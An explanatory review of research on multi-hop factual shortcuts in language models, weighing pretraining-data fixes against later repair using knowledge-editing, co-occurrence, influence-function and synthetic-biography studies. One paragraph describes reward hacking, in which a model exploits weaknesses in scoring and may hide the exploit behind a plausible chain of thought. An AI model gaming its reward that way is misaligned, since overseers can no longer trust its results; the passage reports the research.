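# Should shortcuts in language models be prevented through pretraining data or repaired afterwards?

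## The claim, and what counts as a shortcut

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many questions people ask it require combining several facts. For example, to name the continent that will host the next Olympic Games, a person would recall the host country and then its continent. A model can skip the country and still answer correctly if its training text linked the Games directly to the continent. Researchers call this a shortcut. It usually does no visible harm because the answer is correct, but it fails when a skipped fact changes.

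*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of which continent will host the next Olympic Games to show how a shortcut can cause an error after a model is edited. Suppose a model learned to link "the next Olympic Games" directly to "Asia" when Japan was the host. An engineer then changes the host to France through knowledge editing, which adjusts some of the network's weights (the numbers set by training) to change a single fact. The model now names France as the host country but still gives "Asia" as the continent. The example is hypothetical, but Ju and colleagues did find edited models that gave every new single fact correctly and kept the old answer to the combined question. They concluded that shortcuts should be addressed in the first stage of training. Other researchers would rather repair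 the finished model, spread the work over several stages, or build the network differently.

### Where a model's facts come from

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network reads a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that followed. This objective does not favour working through intermediate steps. If passages about the Games often contain the word "Asia", a direct link between the two lowers the prediction error whether or not the network represents the host country.

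In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports pretraining its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training kept the same objective for about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with more long documents, reasoning and code. Post-training then changed the objective. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training favours the successful ones, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations.

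The boundaries between training stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and defines it as any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining. Developers also generate more of their pretraining text than they used to. The K2 Team's pipelines, for example, generated about 10 trillion tokens. Developers who already generate much of their corpus could therefore try to prevent shortcuts by planning the composition of that text instead of deleting web pages.

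### Two facts and the item between them

Ju and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A two-hop question chains two triples, and the object of one serves as the subject of the other:

(next Olympic Games, host country, Japan) → (Japan, continent, Asia)

Japan is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts and that the question never names. A model could instead store one triple with a combined relation:

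(next Olympic Games, continent of the host country, Asia)

Both routes end at Asia, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy on ordinary questions. If we replace Japan with France, the chain goes through (France, continent, Europe) and the answer changes to Europe. The combined triple has no slot for a country, so it still gives Asia. It is a shortcut because it supplies the answer but leaves out something the answer depends on.

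A model can take both steps internally or in writing. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, define latent multi-hop reasoning as recalling and composing learned facts without generating the intermediate answer. In a chain of thought, the model writes out that France is the host and that France is in Europe before it answers, so it can read the intermediate answer from the text instead of holding it internally. Most of the dispute about shortcuts therefore concerns latent reasoning, although a written chain does not guarantee that the model avoided a shortcut. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, list as an open question whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

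In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out a halfway case, in which a network might learn a second hop that works only for entities that served as bridges in its training examples. They group this with stored answers because both depend on what the combined sentences in training contained. They test for both by asking about entities whose single facts the model has learned but which never appeared in a combined sentence. Neither a stored answer nor a second hop fitted to particular bridges can help with these questions.

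### Memorised text, surface patterns and reward hacking

A model that can recite a news report about the Games word for word has memorised text. *FictionalQA* (2025) measures this by giving a model the opening of a training passage and checking whether the model continues it exactly. The paper separately considers factual memorisation, where a model can answer questions about a fact it has seen only inside documents, and observes that models very often learn facts without reproducing any document that contains them. A stored composite fact is factual memorisation, so a check for copied passages would miss it.

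Surface patterns are another kind of shortcut, one that doesn't depend on any particular fact. For example, given m = 6 + 2, n = m − 3 and p = n + 4, a model can find p by chaining the numbers as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which gives the right answer, 9. If the second line is n = 3 − m instead, the right answer is −1, but a model that ignores the order of subtraction still gets 9. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes this chaining. It also works on numbers the model has never seen together, so counting which names share a paragraph would not detect it.

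Sentence form can also act as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?". This example isn't typical. When they fine-tuned three models on sentences with a fixed form for each subject area, the models gave the expected answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time if random words filled the grammatical slots. Accuracy was 90 to 93 percent with antonyms, as in "Where is Paris undefined?". A strong association between Paris and France could also produce the answer "France" without any influence from syntax, so one wrong answer may not show which kind of shortcut caused it.

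Reward hacking is a problem in reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the intended task. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes it as a gap between a proxy reward, which training maximises, and the true reward, which is often unavailable. For instance, a model can earn the proxy reward on a multiple-choice test by guessing. Papers on reward hacking also use the word "shortcut", including for models whose plausible chain of thought hides an exploit. But the flaw is in the scoring, which better pretraining text would not fix.

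Ju and colleagues' claim is about stored composite facts. Surface patterns are relevant to it because they also come from regularities in training text, and because researchers have found a model's training data easiest to control in arithmetic.

### When a true association becomes a fault

One question Ju and colleagues use is "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?" The dataset gives Jack Dorsey as the bridge and the United States as the answer. "Twitter" and "United States" appear together very often in text because Twitter was an American company. A model without that association would be worse, because the association is what lets it answer "In which country is Twitter based?"

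The same association is a problem when the model uses it to answer the question about the chief executive. In the dataset's edited version, Dorsey becomes a citizen of Latvia. If a model names Dorsey as the chief executive and Latvia as his country but still answers "United States" to the combined question, it has relied on the company rather than the person. Ju and colleagues count it as a shortcut failure when a model gets all the single facts right but leaves the combined answer unchanged.

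That test is sensible, but it probably also flags some cases where the model took no shortcut. Zhang and Chen explain that in an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, the second hop happens in later layers and needs its own copy of each fact. If an edit changes only the copy used for direct questions, the model could find Dorsey, look up the unedited citizenship and output "United States" after completing both hops. The old answer would then be the result of an incomplete edit rather than a shortcut.

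A harder example from Yang and colleagues is the question "In the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth, which country hosted the Summer Olympics?" The answer is the United States, which hosted the Games in 1984 and is also where Johansson was born. Neither her birth year nor that year's host can change, so a model that jumps from the actress to the country will always answer this question correctly. It would be wrong about an American born in 1988, when Seoul was the host city. The correct answer about Johansson is therefore no evidence that the model can combine facts, so Yang and colleagues keep such cases out of their test. They consider that a model may be exploiting a shortcut when it could answer correctly from only part of the question, such as the actress's name or the phrase "the country of", after which "United States" is a good guess whoever the question concerns.

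An association is therefore a fault only relative to a question whose answer should change with the bridge but does not. This limits how the data can be changed to fix the problem. Removing every passage that mentions both Twitter and the United States would remove true and useful knowledge, and the model would still need a way to get from the company to its chief executive to a country.

### The claim and its four premises

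Ju and colleagues call for work to "constrain shortcut generation during the pretraining phase". They infer this recommendation from two already trained models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2, and did not test it by pretraining a model. In those two models, shortcut failures were more common for pairs of names that often appear in the same passage, and switching off selected neurons only partly fixed the problem. The recommendation is right only if four things are true.

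1. Shortcuts come from the corpus. A correlation with word counts is a start, but the same text might produce shortcuts in one network and not in another.
2. Repairs after pretraining are incomplete. Ju and colleagues argue that shortcuts are too numerous for anyone to find and erase one at a time. That is persuasive about repairs that go fact by fact. It says little about further training that changes how a model handles multi-hop questions in general.
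3. Developers can shape the data so that a model learns to compose. Taking away a shortcut does not supply the ability it stood in for.
4. The gain is worth the cost. Text that teaches composition takes up room that other text could have used.

The premise about learning to compose seems the most open to challenge. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models could correctly answer when Thierry was born and who Zinedine's closest friend was (Thierry), but failed on "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Adding text that combined facts helped only with people who appeared in such text. Karmim and colleagues call this inability to combine facts "a pretraining failure", which seems to support acting early. But if every entity needs its own combined examples, prevention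 has the same weakness as erasing neurons, because someone has to go through the facts one by one.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* that, under a fixed training budget, including more worked reasoning leaves room for fewer individual facts, and a model cannot combine facts it never learned. They also note that developers are already moving reasoning data into pretraining, so the question now is how much to include and what kind.

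### The rival positions

One argument for repairing shortcuts later is that the world changes after any corpus is complete. When a new Olympic host is chosen, a model will need an update however well its developers chose the original text. Later training can also do more than correct individual facts. Pan and colleagues describe work in which fine-tuning moved models from guessing on surface plausibility to retrieving the intermediate entities in sequence. If a model can write out its steps, prompting it for a chain of thought may also make the latent shortcut matter much less. Someone can therefore accept that shortcuts come from pretraining text and still deny that pretraining is the place to deal with them.

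Others would intervene at several stages of training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on invented arithmetic problems and varied each stage separately. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems the models could solve when the practice problems were just beyond that range. It helped the models apply their skills in a new kind of setting only if pretraining had included some of that setting, though about 1 percent of the data was enough. With the same amount of compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning alone. However, the models wrote out their solutions, so the experiments tested explicit reasoning and did not show whether the findings hold for latent composition.

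The remaining position is that the model or its training objective should change, not the text. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so a fact that the early layers can retrieve may be unavailable to the later layers that perform the second hop. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, which makes the same stored facts available at both steps. *DiscoLoop* (2026) finds that a plain looped model does compose facts instead of storing two-hop answers, but is unreliable outside its training distribution. Zhang and Chen built looped models that feed the bridge entity into the second pass as if it were an input word. Two of their three designs answered questions about held-out entities almost perfectly when training scored only the final answer. When training scored every token, as language-model pretraining does, one of those two never learned to answer them,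 and the other learned to but then lost some accuracy. The facts and sentences were the same in both cases, so the difference here came from the training objective.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found the opposite kind of result. They kept an ordinary GPT-2-like network and changed only how the training data presented single facts, so that each fact also appeared in the position it would occupy as a second hop. The model then composed facts it had never seen together. Both experiments used small networks and invented facts, but together they suggest that neither the corpus nor the architecture alone determines whether a model composes facts.

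## Counting entity pairs in training text

If shortcuts come from the corpus, a model should take them more often when the first and last names in a chain of facts often appear together in its training text. Researchers can check this without training a new model. They count how often the two names appear in the same passage (their co-occurrence) and compare the counts with the behaviour of a trained model.

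The method predates the dispute about multi-hop questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) lists Razeghi and colleagues (2022) among several groups who found that a model's reasoning depends on how often similar problems appear in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on factual questions correlates strongly with how often the entities co-occur in training text.

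Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended the counting from names to phrases. They matched phrases in questions with phrases of similar meaning in the answers, and counted how often each pair shared a document in the Pile, the training corpus of the open Pythia models. They computed a rank correlation between these frequencies and the probabilities the models gave to the answer phrases. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, and not significant for translation. Once the models were large enough, performance rose with the counts on all the tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that this could be because the models memorise more of the frequent material, or because more relevant text helps them generalise.

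Counts can also predict when a model will learn a fact. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used the frequencies of short token sequences to predict how strongly three small Pythia models would favor the right answer at each point in training. On new facts, the predictions explained about 78 percent of the variation.

These studies concern single facts or self-contained problems. Ju and colleagues instead counted pairs of names that only a chain of facts connects.

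### The two ends of a chain

Ju and colleagues used MQuAKE-CF-3K, a dataset for testing knowledge editing. It has 1,000 chains each of two, three and four hops, taken from the database Wikidata. For each chain, they counted the passages that mention both the first subject and the final object, ignoring the steps between them. They searched English Wikipedia and a sample of about 10 billion tokens from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

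More than two thirds of the pairs occurred together at least once, some of them over 10,000 times. Twitter and the United States appeared together in 35,435 passages in Wikipedia and 205,862 in the Dolma sample. The question "Who is the head of state of the country whose citizen is Jerry Rivers?" has the answer Donald Trump, and those two names never appeared together in either corpus. Ju and colleagues describe the co-occurring pairs as shortcuts, but they had not yet tested a model. A passage that mentions Twitter and the United States gives a model the opportunity to link them, but it may have nothing to do with anyone's citizenship.

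Ju and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.74 between the Wikipedia counts and the Dolma counts, which does not measure how closely counts track shortcuts. They use it to justify treating Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training text of their two models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2. That is reasonable as an approximation, and they list it as a limitation. Meta never published LLaMA-2's corpus, so a pair with a count of zero may still have appeared in it many times. The same problem affects any study of a model whose developer keeps the training text private.

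Some of the counts look wrong, too. Ju and colleagues give 25,834 Wikipedia co-occurrences for Fanta and Atlanta, where the drink's manufacturer has its headquarters. If each row of their Wikipedia data counts once, that is about one row in 250, which seems implausibly high for a soft drink. The cause might be a plain text search for "Fanta", which would also match "fantasy" and "fantastic". Newer tools reduce this kind of error. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a 3.6-billion-token corpus with about 400 million labelled mentions of 7.3 million entities. The labels come from hyperlinks, software that matches names to entities, and software that works out what pronouns and other indirect mentions refer to.

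### Neurons shared with the single facts

Ju and colleagues next examined the neurons in GPT-J. They reasoned that a model should use more of the neurons it uses for the separate facts when it works through a chain than when it takes a shortcut.

To find the important neurons they used a method called Knowledge Neurons. It raises one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w̄ in small steps and adds up how sharply the probability P of the correct answer responds:

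Attr(w) = (w̄ / m) × Σ ∂P(k·w̄/m)/∂w, summed over k = 1 to m

Ju and colleagues took m = 20 steps and kept the neurons with a score above 0.2. They then measured the overlap between the neurons for the single-hop questions and those for the multi-hop question:

overlap = |N_single ∩ N_multi| / |N_single|

With a few-shot prompt, which first shows the model some example questions and answers, the overlap was 3.41 percent for pairs that co-occur at most ten times and 2.89 percent for more frequent pairs. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it was 3.61 and 3.46 percent. Both differences are in the direction Ju and colleagues predicted, but they are small. The gap between rare and frequent pairs also appeared when they repeated the measurement on 500 chains with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. The benefit of the chain of thought was slightly less stable and disappeared for rare pairs at the lowest threshold,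 where the overlap was 3.01 percent with it and 3.09 percent without it.

The overlap measure has a low ceiling, so a value of 3 percent doesn't show that the model hardly uses the single facts. Ju and colleagues report that the single-hop set is about ten times as large as the multi-hop set because it covers two to four questions. (They define it as the intersection of the neurons for those questions, but this explanation of its size only makes sense for a union.) If one set is a tenth the size of the other, the overlap cannot go much above 10 percent even when the model reuses every neuron. The overlap also falls whenever a multi-hop question has fewer important neurons, whatever the reason, so a difference of half a point could reflect either a shortcut or a question that is easier for the model.

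### Edits that leave the old answer in place

The editing experiment tests behaviour more directly. Ju and colleagues changed facts in both models with three editing methods: MEND, which uses a trained editor to adjust the weights; ROME, which inserts a fact into one layer; and MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. They then asked each multi-hop question in three wordings and counted the shortcut failures, where the model gets every single fact right but still gives the old answer to the combined question.

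Between 14.6 and 24.1 percent of the chains had at least one shortcut failure, depending on the model and method. About 9 to 12 percent had a shortcut failure on all three wordings. Ju and colleagues describe the result as roughly 20 percent of failures, but their table gives percentages of all edited chains, not of failures. Other wrong answers were more common, and a model with every shortcut removed would still usually fail these questions. In 39 to 58 percent of chains, the model got the single facts right but gave at least one combined answer that was neither the old one nor the new one.

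Chains with more shortcut failures had a higher average co-occurrence count, especially those that failed on all three wordings. But the counts run from zero to more than 40,000, so a few very frequent pairs could dominate the averages. Ju and colleagues also report results for only the chains whose end names co-occur more than ten times. They started from these chains when they tried to erase the neurons responsible for the shortcuts. The results below compare these chains with the full set before any erasing.

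| Model and editing method | Shortcut failures, all chains (%) | Shortcut failures, frequent pairs (%) | Successes, all chains (%) | Successes, frequent pairs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, MEND | 19.0 | 25.8 | 23.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 14.6 | 18.8 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 19.2 | 25.9 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 21.0 | 31.1 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 24.1 | 32.1 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
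| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 21.6 | 29.3 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

Frequent pairs had more shortcut failures in all six comparisons, by 4 to 10 points, which is the paper's best evidence that shortcuts correlate with co-occurrence. But frequent pairs also had more successes in all six. The ratio of shortcut failures to successes was slightly lower for frequent pairs with ROME and MEMIT on both models, and higher only with MEND.

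One explanation is that frequent pairs involve better-known entities. A chain counts as a success or a shortcut failure only if the model gets the facts right after the edit, which it probably does more often for Twitter than for Jerry Rivers. Familiarity would then raise both columns without making shortcuts more likely among the chains where the model knows the facts. A fairer comparison would match chains for how well the model knows each entity and vary only whether the two ends occur together. Ju and colleagues instead conclude that facts with shortcuts are easier to edit but also carry more risk.

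The table also shows that counts alone don't determine how often a model takes a shortcut. Both models answered questions about the same chains, but after ROME edits, LLaMA-2 had shortcut failures on 24.1 percent of them and GPT-J on 14.6 percent. In later experiments that altered a model's internal signals, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that direct recall of an answer seems to matter more in weaker models and on harder questions.

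Co-occurrence counts can also help researchers choose test questions. Yang and colleagues used co-occurrence to screen the questions in their test set, SOCRATES, so that a direct link between the end names is less likely.

### Corpus patterns in written reasoning

In five of Ju and colleagues' six comparisons, the overlap was higher with a chain of thought than without one. This suggests that models take fewer shortcuts between entities when they write out their steps. But a model produces each step by predicting the next token, so frequent phrases in the corpus can cause errors there too.

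Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, developed a method called STIM to look for this. At each token of a written solution, STIM takes the 20 candidates that the model considered most likely. It then computes rank correlations between their probabilities and three kinds of count from the corpus:

- The local score uses the number of times each candidate follows the words immediately before it.
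- The long-range score uses co-occurrence with the five tokens in the question that most influenced the choice.
- The mid-range score uses co-occurrence with five influential tokens in the model's own answer so far.

For example, the local score is

STIM_local = ρ({P(xᵢ | context)}, {count(w xᵢ)}), for i = 1 to 20

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, xᵢ is a candidate and w is the longest run of preceding words that appears in the corpus followed by the token the model chose. Whichever of the three scores is highest counts as the dominant source. In one problem the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, against 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range. Li and colleagues infer that the model continued a common phrase instead of counting.

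They tested the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on four tasks: school word problems, the arithmetic formulas from those problems, counting items in a list, and capitalising book titles. Each task also had unfamiliar versions, such as arithmetic in base 2 or lists of rare fruits. A second model located the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and GPT-4o marked which tokens in that step were wrong.

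On the ordinary word problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67 percent of the wrong tokens. The share fell to 47 percent on the unfamiliar versions and ranged from 44 to 66 percent on the other tasks. In a partial repeat on the 7-billion-parameter model, the highest share was 57 percent.

Li and colleagues say that local memorisation leads to up to 67 percent of wrong tokens, a stronger claim than their measurement supports. One of the three scores has to come out highest, even if the corpus had little to do with the error. Next-token training also teaches a model to match the frequencies in its text, so we should expect high local scores on many correct tokens. On the familiar versions of the tasks, correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones. Wrong steps had the higher scores on the unfamiliar versions, where a habit learned from common text is more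 likely to be wrong.

The scores do help to locate errors. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was one of the wrong tokens 31 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a random choice. There is some doubt about the counts, though, because two papers name different pretraining corpora for OLMo 2. Li and colleagues searched Dolma 1.7, which they describe as the pretraining corpus. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, who retrained smaller OLMo 2 models for *Rewriting History* (2025), identify it as OLMo 2 Mix 1124.

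Writing out steps can also make a model less accurate. OLMo 2 capitalised ordinary book titles correctly 87.5 percent of the time when it answered directly, but only 26.7 percent of the time with a chain of thought. Li and colleagues think the extra steps gave it more chances to follow a spurious pattern. So a chain of thought does not fully protect against habits learned from the corpus. But these habits differ from the ones Ju and colleagues studied. "Appearing 5 times" is a legitimate phrase, and separating pairs of entities in the training text could not prevent the error.

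### Documents that show a procedure

To count pairs, a researcher must decide beforehand what kind of text matters. Influence functions avoid this by scoring each document in a sample. The score estimates how much the likelihood of a particular answer would change if training gave that document a little more or less weight:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here L is the model's loss on document x, f measures the probability the model assigns to the answer, θ is the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

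Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple linear equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Ruis and colleagues found that for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did include documents containing the result of a step, but these documents ranked outside the top 500.

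The influential documents for reasoning often showed how to do the calculation. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of the line through two points. Documents that demonstrate the slope calculation in code or algebra were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, although the numbers were different. We would expect this if the model had learned a procedure, because a stored answer would help with only one question.

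This result need not conflict with STIM, because the two studies looked at different cases. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80 percent of the time, while Li and colleagues' 67 percent figure applies to mistakes. A model could easily learn a procedure from its corpus and still wrongly produce a common phrase while carrying it out.

The main weakness of the influence study is its sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining text. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that the models rely on rare documents the sample missed, because the documents they did find were so relevant to the questions. They also left the fine-tuning data out of the analysis.

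Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to cover every case in pretraining and could concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures. If this also held for chains of facts, prevention would take much less effort than Karmim and colleagues' experiments imply. In those experiments, a model could combine facts about people only if they had appeared in combined text. But arithmetic is a favourable case because the same rule gives the slope for any two points. No rule gives the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, so the model has to store that fact where it can reach it at the second step. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) found that strategies and solution plans helped models more than definitions and theorems did, but it supplied them when the models were answering questions, so it provides little evidence about pretraining.

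### Taking the pairs out

A correlation between co-occurrence counts and a model's behavior does not establish that the co-occurrences cause that behavior. To test this, researchers have to change the training text and train again, and so far studies that do this with real text have mostly covered single facts.

Nadkarni and colleagues studied OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They picked facts that a model had just learned, went back to the previous saved state, and replaced the documents in the next stretch of training that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact. When they repeated that stretch, accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always naming the most common answer. The model stopped learning the facts only when they replaced every document that mentioned either entity, which was 17 to 44 percent of all documents in the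 stretch. Part of the remaining accuracy may come from co-occurrences earlier in training. They also suggest that the model may have linked the two entities through a chain of other documents, which would be a kind of composition.

For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on Wikipedia, with and without the sentences that mention both entities of a fact. The filtered text also left out sentences that mention only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common. Accuracy on facts with at least ten co-occurrences fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The filter probably missed some unusual names for the entities, but the result still suggests that co-occurrence is a poor measure of where a model's facts come from. Earlier work by Christoph and colleagues (2025) offers a partial explanation, which is that a model can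 get a fact right by guessing a common answer or drawing on related facts. Guessing may also explain some of Ju and colleagues' shortcut failures, where an old answer such as "United States" is also a good guess.

Sindlinger and colleagues then checked which sentences rank highest by influence functions for the facts that the filtered model had failed to learn. On Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both entities, and 66 percent mentioned just one. This calls for some caution about Ruis and colleagues' results too. If influence scores often miss the sentences that state a fact, then failing to find an answer near the top of a ranking is weak evidence that the model did not use it. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is more secure, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

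*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) made a much broader change to training by suppressing the training signal linked to entities throughout pretraining, and the models lost almost all ability to recall facts without being given a document. This confirms that such knowledge comes from pretraining, but a developer who wants to prevent shortcuts would want to keep the single facts.

Developers also cannot tell which documents to remove just by knowing which ones influenced a model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment on toxic language by Coalson and colleagues (2025). Dropping the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 percent. Dropping half the documents reduced it by a third and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Finding the specific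 tokens responsible and suppressing them during pretraining was more effective, cutting toxicity at least fourfold.

For shortcuts, the equivalent experiment would remove the passages that link Twitter to the United States, keep the ones about its chief executive and his citizenship, and test whether the model starts to reach the country by first identifying the chief executive. This is difficult with web text because the same passage often mentions the company, the chief executive and the country.

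## Small models trained from scratch on invented facts

Researchers can keep mentions of the company, the chief executive and the country separate if they write the training text themselves. They invent people, give them random birthplaces, employers and friends, turn these facts into sentences, and train a small model only on those sentences, so they know everything the model has seen. If they add one kind of sentence for half of the people and change nothing else, that addition is the only likely cause of any difference between the two halves.

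Random facts also make guessing harder. Most Americans have American friends, so a model could often guess the nationality of a real person's friend without knowing who the friend is. An invented person's friend is no more likely than anyone else to come from the same city. Training these models takes little compute. Karmim and colleagues needed about eight hours on four graphics processors to pretrain one, so they were able to compare ten versions of the text.

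### Storing a fact and being able to use it

A two-hop question tests composition only if the model can answer questions about each fact separately. This ability depends partly on how the training text presents the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1, Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2024) by pretraining a model on biographies of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people and tested it on questions about the others.

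A model trained on only one biography per person could reproduce the text but failed most of the questions about those people. It could answer them when trained on several biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order. With one fixed text, a model can predict someone's employer from all the words before it. If the wording and order vary, the name is the only reliable cue, so the model learns to associate the employer with the name.

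In *Part 3.2, Knowledge Manipulation* (2025), Allen-Zhu and Li tested simple operations on facts that a model could already retrieve. A model might retrieve two people's birth dates but be unable to tell reliably who was born first, or whether one of them was born in an even-numbered month. It could do this only if its training included written steps and it wrote out the dates before answering. It could almost never retrieve a name from a birth date.

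Varied wording therefore makes facts retrievable but doesn't ensure that the model can use them in other ways. The problem also occurs when a question involves a single fact rather than a chain, as the question about an even-numbered month does.

### One question through the design

Karmim and colleagues added relations between people to these biographies, which makes two-hop questions possible. In one of their examples, Marcus Halloway has a friend, Delia Crane, who was born in Ashford. The two-hop question is "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?", and Delia Crane is the bridge entity.

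Each of the 100,000 people has a biography that gives six attributes, such as birthday, university and employer, and names one friend and one enemy. Each biography has five versions, with different wording and the attributes in shuffled order, following Allen-Zhu and Li. The model can learn from Marcus's biographies that Delia is his friend, and from hers that she was born in Ashford.

Karmim and colleagues then split the people into two groups of 50,000. Friends and enemies always belong to the same group. For the exposed group they added text that combines facts, in up to four formats:

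- An implicit sentence leaves out the bridge: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford."
- An explicit sentence names it: "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford."
- An implicit triple is a structured record that links Marcus to Ashford through the single relation "friend.birthcity".
- An explicit triple is a record that links Marcus to Delia and then Delia to Ashford.

The held-out group has only biographies. No held-out person appears in the combined text, even as someone else's friend.

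After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They then tested it on the remaining quarter and the held-out group, requiring it to answer without writing any steps. Each person has eight facts, so asking for every fact about a person's friend and enemy gives 16 two-hop questions per person.

The table shows results for GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 124 million parameters. The exposed people in the table are those whose questions were not used in fine-tuning.

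| Text added for exposed people | Two-hop, exposed (exact match) | Two-hop, exposed (first token only) | Two-hop, held-out | Single facts, held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | near 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Explicit sentences | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Implicit sentences | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Implicit triples | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| All four formats | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

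Exact match requires the whole answer to be right. Scoring only the first token is more lenient, since for a birthday the model may only need to get the month right.

Without added text, the model recalled 97 percent of the single facts about both exposed and held-out people but could combine almost none of them. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better on held-out people. Implicit text made a large difference for exposed people, but two-hop accuracy for held-out people was 0.01 or 0.02 in all nine conditions with added text.

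Explicit text did not help on its own. When the model has to predict "Ashford" in the explicit sentence, it has just read "Delia Crane", so the single fact about her is enough. Training doesn't require it to get from Marcus to Ashford without seeing her name. Developers who generate text that spells out every step may therefore do little to improve latent reasoning. Karmim and colleagues say that explicit text becomes useful in combination with implicit text. Adding explicit sentences to implicit ones raised the first-token score from 0.62 to 0.73, but adding explicit triples to implicit ones left it at 0.79.

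The researchers also tried to teach composition through fine-tuning alone. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, adding two-hop questions barely improved the scores. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the model got 99 percent of the two-hop questions about exposed people right but only 1 percent of the single-fact questions about held-out people. These results are part of their argument that the problem is a pretraining failure. They show that the fine-tuning the researchers tried could not repair these particular models.

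### The cost in single facts

The added text made the model worse at recalling facts about the held-out people. With implicit triples, it answered 40 percent of the single-fact questions about them, down from 97 percent. Karmim and colleagues think this is because the biographies made up only 30 percent of each training batch once they added combined text. That can't be the whole explanation, because implicit sentences took up the same share of each batch as implicit triples, and the model still recalled 75 percent of the facts.

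The loss also depends on the architecture. A Llama-style model, which uses a newer version of the transformer design, recalled 99 percent of the held-out facts after training with implicit triples. So combined text does not always cause the loss, and a developer could not predict it from the data mixture alone.

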